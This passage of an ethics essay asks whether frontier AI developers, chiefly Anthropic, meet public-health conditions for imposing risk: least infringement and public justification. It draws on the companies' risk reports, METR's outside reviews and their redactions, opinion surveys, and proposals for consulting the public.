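A company that says it cannot slow down alone owes the public its support for rules that would slow everyone down. Anthropic has partly done this by asking Congress for speed limits, and in June it backed a pause if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" and that democratic governments must set the rules.

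Some critics doubt that the companies mean it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's call in June did not seem genuine to him and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but objects that Amodei's company is winning it and should not be trusted to set the pace. A leading company may also like rules that keep every company in its current position.

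A proposed rule can be good even if the motives behind it are doubtful, and outsiders can judge a company's sincerity by what it does. A company could show sincerity by supporting a limit that restricts it at least as much as its rivals, promising to follow the limit as soon as a named set of competitors agrees, and letting inspectors check that it has kept its word. Anthropic has taken the third step and part of the first. But none of the leading developers has shown that its current speed is the slowest it could safely adopt, and the most detailed outside estimate suggests that one of the more cautious companies has roughly doubled its pace. On that evidence, developers do not yet meet the condition of least infringement.

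## Public justification: has the case been made to those at risk?

A developer that met the other four conditions would still owe an explanation to the people it endangers. Childress and colleagues' condition of public justification requires an explanation "whenever possible", which allows for emergencies. For example, a health officer who has to close a contaminated well at night can explain why the next morning. Developers can hardly claim an emergency, because some of them have been working towards general AI for more than a decade.

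Childress and colleagues base this condition on respect, trust and accountability. Secrecy undermines accountability because people can't challenge reasons they have never heard. Respect matters even when a decision turns out well. If a company built general AI in secret and nothing went wrong, it might never lose anyone's trust, but it would still have failed to respect people by risking everyone's life without telling them.

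The reasons must be ones that people could in principle accept, even if they oppose the policy. A shopkeeper may think a quarantine is a mistake and still recognise that stopping an epidemic counts in its favour. But the shopkeeper has no cause to accept a company's higher share price as a reason for being put in danger.

### Accountability before the decision

Childress and colleagues also describe a wider duty, public accountability, which requires officials to ask people for their views while forming a policy and to defend it afterwards.

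The public should even help define the risk. The paper's example, from a 1996 report by the US National Research Council, is dioxin, a toxic chemical that waste incinerators can release. Scientists can study how a given dose affects health. But people living near a planned incinerator may also worry about other chemicals, and about illnesses other than cancer. Even a flawless study of dioxin and cancer could miss much of what concerns them.

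AI developers choose which dangers to measure, and concentrate on biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. A developer that asked the public might find that people also care whether humans will still make the important decisions in a world that AI has made safe.

Childress and colleagues turn to the philosopher Norman Daniels for a fair procedure. Daniels studied how health systems decide which treatments to pay for when people disagree about the principles. He requires decision-makers to publish their reasons, to rely on reasons and evidence that fair-minded people would agree are relevant, and to let people appeal decisions and have them revised. An insurer that refuses to pay for a new cancer drug, for example, should publish its reasons, base them on the drug's benefits or cost, and let the patient challenge the refusal with new evidence. In work with James Sabin, Daniels added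 that somebody must enforce these rules.

AI developers come closest to meeting the first requirement, since they publish a good deal. They do worst on appeals. Someone who thinks Anthropic should not train its next model has nowhere to take the complaint. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep it to its public mission, but outsiders cannot bring appeals to it. Mowshowitz (2026) also writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a sound governance body rather than one devoted to AI safety.

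### Disclosure, justification, consultation and consent

A developer could offer people four different things, which are easy to confuse. The table uses the incinerator to separate them.

| | A city planning an incinerator | A developer of general AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Publishes the expected emissions | Publishes its models' abilities, failures and dangers |
| **Justification** | Explains why burning the waste is better than the alternatives | Explains why building general AI is better than not building it |
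| **Consultation** | Asks residents first, and may change the plan | Asks people first, and may build differently, later or not at all |
| **Consent** | Builds only if residents agree | Builds only if people agree, individually or by a democratic vote |

The fifth condition requires justification and whatever disclosure people need to judge it. Public accountability also requires consultation. Consent would remove much of the objection to the risk, but the 2002 framework does not always require it.

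Even full disclosure of a risk can fail to justify imposing it. Suppose the city publishes every emission figure and admits that the incinerator will probably cause 40 early deaths over its lifetime, but never explains why it rejected a recycling scheme that would have caused none. Residents would still not know why they should accept the incinerator.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 contains a similar case. Since May 2025 the company has used classifiers, programs meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The report revealed an eleven-month gap in this protection, which lasted until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company deserves credit for admitting a gap that outsiders might never have found. But people who read the admission learned about a danger without being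 given a reason to accept it.

### What developers have published

A public justification of the risk-reduction claim could be short. A developer might estimate, for example, that dangers other than AI pose a 9% existential risk this century, that general AI would cut this to 4%, and that general AI would itself pose a 3% risk. The total would fall from 9% to about 7%. The developer would also have to explain why vaccines and treaties could not do as well, and what evidence would change its mind. Critics could then argue that the 3% is too low or that the fall from 9% to 4% is wishful thinking.

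No leading developer appears to have published a comparison of this kind. Their safety frameworks come closest to a formal policy on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what safeguards it should have in place when a model acquires them. These plans for building safely take the decision to build as given. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

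Risk reports go further because they state how dangerous the company thinks its models are. Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of such reports at first but changed his mind because the company revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. But "low" is too vague for readers to judge whether the risk is worth taking. People could reasonably use it for a risk of one in a thousand, which might be worth taking to prevent pandemics, or for one in twenty, which might not be.

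Anthropic has also described the danger to investors, in the prospectus it had to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its section on risks takes up 90 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. An average reader would need more than four hours to read Anthropic's. Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought that the company played down the danger.

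A prospectus is written for investors, who can buy something else if they dislike the risk. A farmer in Kenya has no such choice about bearing the risk of extinction from general AI. The prospectus explains what might go wrong with an investment, and was never meant to explain to everyone else why the company should be allowed to endanger them.

The reasons given to investors are also in tension with those given to the public. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's core plan depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. In public, Amodei has asked for a legal limit on the speed of the same process. The two positions are consistent, because a company can want a rule for the whole industry that it would not risk following alone. But avoiding a loss to rivals is a reason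 for shareholders to accept the plan, and people outside the company need a different reason.

Amodei explains the lack of a number by rejecting the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. He writes that with the right choices, "we can make [the risks] very small" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

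Amodei is right that the risk is not fixed. The risk of an operation also varies with the surgeon, but a surgeon can still tell patients how often the operation goes wrong when he performs it. Amodei could similarly estimate the risk if governments adopt his proposals and the risk if they do not, and say which he expects. In September 2025 he told an Axios event that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. But he has not published a matching estimate of how much AI would reduce the danger from pandemics or nuclear war, so nobody can tell from his figures whether he thinks the risk is worth taking.

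### What outside assessors can add

Most people couldn't check a developer's technical claims even with all the data, so they have to rely on someone who can. For its study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR saw internal forecasts, test scores for unreleased models and details of how the company divides its computing power. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not pay for the work but gave METR free use of its models.

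METR had worked on weaker terms shortly before. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For the later study, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

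OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements have already given the public information it would not otherwise have had. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. It concluded that the public report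 had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's wording was literally true and, given the company's own doubts, defensible. But a shop that advertises "less than £2" for something costing £1.97 is not trying to help customers understand the price. Childress and colleagues ask for honest disclosure of relevant information, and the possibility that the figure was above two was relevant to anyone wondering how much time society had to prepare. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR the private version and let METR publish the criticism.

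An assessor can also accept every fact in a report and find that those facts do not support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that Anthropic's February argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself. After an earlier version of the review, METR expected Anthropic to change the public report. This is a small example of the revision that Daniels wants, though only an invited expert had the chance to ask for it.

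The limits became obvious in November, when METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have helped readers judge whether the acceleration would continue.

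A developer could reply that patients take medicines without seeing the manufacturer's confidential data, because they trust the regulator that saw it. This is a reasonable defence of expert review, but a drug regulator answers to an elected government and can refuse to approve a medicine, whereas METR can only publish its findings, minus whatever the company redacts.

### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for business

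Childress and colleagues accept in a note that "in rare cases" officials may temporarily withhold some information. Their examples are serious concerns about national security, data that may be unreliable, and information that could do harm if made public, such as news of a cluster of suicides.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions partly fits the last example. The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster progress makes everyone less safe, publishing information that speeds it up would be reckless, and it would make a company that calls for slower development look foolish.

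But the same information is valuable to competitors. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic in late November for the full METR report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. White describes the missing material as "highly commercially sensitive" and likely to speed up other developers, and admits that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Protecting a company's market position is not among the reasons that Childress and colleagues give for secrecy. Since protecting Anthropic's position and avoiding speeding up other developers would require the same redactions, outsiders can't tell which motive decided the matter.

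One way to find out is to offer to keep the information secret. Byrne (2026) did this in a reply the same day, asking for the report in confidence by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced the concern that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". A parliamentary committee does not build AI models, so giving it a confidential copy would not help any developer move faster unless the copy leaked.

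Anthropic could worry about that, and about requests from less friendly legislatures if it agreed to this one. A supervised reading room with no copies would remove most of the danger of a leak. It would also fit Childress and colleagues' advice to disclose only the confidential information that is needed, and only to those who need it. People who represent the public at risk are good candidates to receive it. If Anthropic refuses the confidential request too, the safety explanation will be harder to believe.

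The exception also covers only some information, for a limited time. Anthropic is withholding most of the best evidence, which is a lot, and has not said when it will release it. AI research methods go out of date quickly, so a promise to publish after two years would probably do the company little harm. White says, though, that Anthropic continues to assess the trade-off.

### Which reasons could people accept?

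The risk-reduction claim does well on one part of the test, because almost anyone can see that protecting people from pandemics and nuclear war is a good reason to act, whatever their religion or politics. A developer that could support the claim with evidence would have a justification that people could accept in principle, including many who thought the risk too high.

Some people who favour building advanced AI have other reasons, which are much harder to defend in public, such as the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Concern for future people can be a public reason, since most people care about their grandchildren's generation and governments often appeal to that concern when they protect forests or limit debt. But some arguments depend on treating the failure to create trillions of happy people as a loss on the scale of trillions of deaths. Philosophers have disagreed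 about that comparison for decades, so a person can reasonably reject it, and a developer should not stake that person's life on it.

The welfare of AI systems raises the same difficulty more sharply. AI Frontiers describes a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom about digital minds that might get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. The paper discusses a compromise in which such minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest. AI Frontiers argues that the great majority of the public rejects the worldview behind such proposals, and that letting it guide AI development would be profoundly undemocratic.

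A reason can be valid even if it is unpopular. Most people once rejected the case against slavery, but abolitionists were still right to make it. A modest concern for AI welfare could win wide acceptance, as laws against cruelty to animals have. But people facing extinction could hardly accept that the happiness of the AI systems replacing them made up for it, and nobody yet knows whether AI systems can be happy.

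AI Frontiers cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. This is one person's guess, and it does not justify assuming that any particular company acts on such views. But the possibility that some developers hold them makes candour more important. Childress and colleagues accept that people may support public health for different ultimate reasons, as long as they "identify and inform others of their various goals". A developer whose leaders hoped to fill the universe with digital minds would fail that test if it told the public only about benefits such as new vaccines.

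### What surveys have found

Public opinion so far is largely unfavourable to developers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in September and October 2025. It found that 64% wanted developers to wait until they could prove such systems safe and controllable, or never to build them, while only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for Control AI, another campaign group. Of these, 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Only 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

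The sponsors wanted these answers, and many respondents had probably never thought about superintelligence before. But other evidence suggests that the unease is real. In a Pew Research Center study published in April 2025, 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Stanton wrote that voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI", although an election can't show what they think of any one AI policy.

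Americans and Britons make up only about 5% of humanity, and people elsewhere may disagree with them. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* reports that 83% of people in China thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. The question was about existing products, which people can like without wanting superintelligence, but the gap is a reason not to assume that Western polls represent world opinion.

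None of these surveys included the risk-reduction claim. A better question would be whether people would accept, say, a 5% chance that AI kills everyone in return for halving the danger from pandemics and war. Some might well say yes. A developer that believes its argument should want to know, and could pay for such a survey in many countries for much less than it costs to train a leading model.

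### Can a company consult the world?

To publish a justification for building general AI, a company only needs to write a document and have it translated. It doesn't need to consult eight billion people, many of whom have never used AI or read about it. Developers can object that such a consultation is impossible, which is a decisive objection to seeking everyone's individual consent but not to publishing a justification.

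Consultation is also easier than it sounds, because a well-chosen sample can represent a much larger group. In 2021, 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world heard evidence and agreed on a declaration at a Global Assembly on climate change. AI developers have tried something similar on smaller questions. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. People who can advise a company on how its chatbot should behave can also advise it on whether to build general AI, although their answer would matter only if the company was prepared to stop.

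A hundred people chosen by lottery could not authorise anyone to risk the lives of the rest. A landowner who cannot get the agreement of everyone whose home his dam might flood has to take the plan to a public authority rather than decide for them. The difficulty of consulting the world is likewise a reason for governments to decide, and Amodei himself has warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

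Governments have so far left many of these decisions to the companies. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Later that month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to give evidence. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions it might put to them, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing.

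A developer might answer that the public has agreed through its representatives, because elected governments know what the developer is doing and have chosen not to stop it. This argument has some weight in the United States, where the government has encouraged AI development. But legislation there has largely stalled, as Stanton notes, and a legislature that has never voted on whether companies may build general AI has not approved it.

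Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, objects on more practical grounds that AI could go from an amusing toy to something as capable as a country of geniuses in the years Congress takes to act. This is a serious problem, but developers partly control it, since they set the pace of development and hold much of the information that legislators lack. Mowshowitz and the journalist Kelsey Piper want Congress to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows, which would be quicker than passing a law.

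No single government can represent humanity, and some do not even represent their own citizens. But many governments acting under an agreement would represent far more of the people at risk than a company's board does. Those governments would owe the public the same explanation, because Childress and colleagues wrote the public justification condition for officials.

Until governments decide, the duty to explain stays with the developers. Anthropic has disclosed a good deal and has let outsiders criticise it in public. But neither Anthropic nor its main rivals have shown the people they endanger, with numbers and reasons, why building general AI should leave them safer than not building it. They therefore fail the condition of public justification. It is probably the easiest of the five to meet, since a company that has done the calculation could publish it next week. No company should rely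 on the claim that building is safer without having done that calculation.
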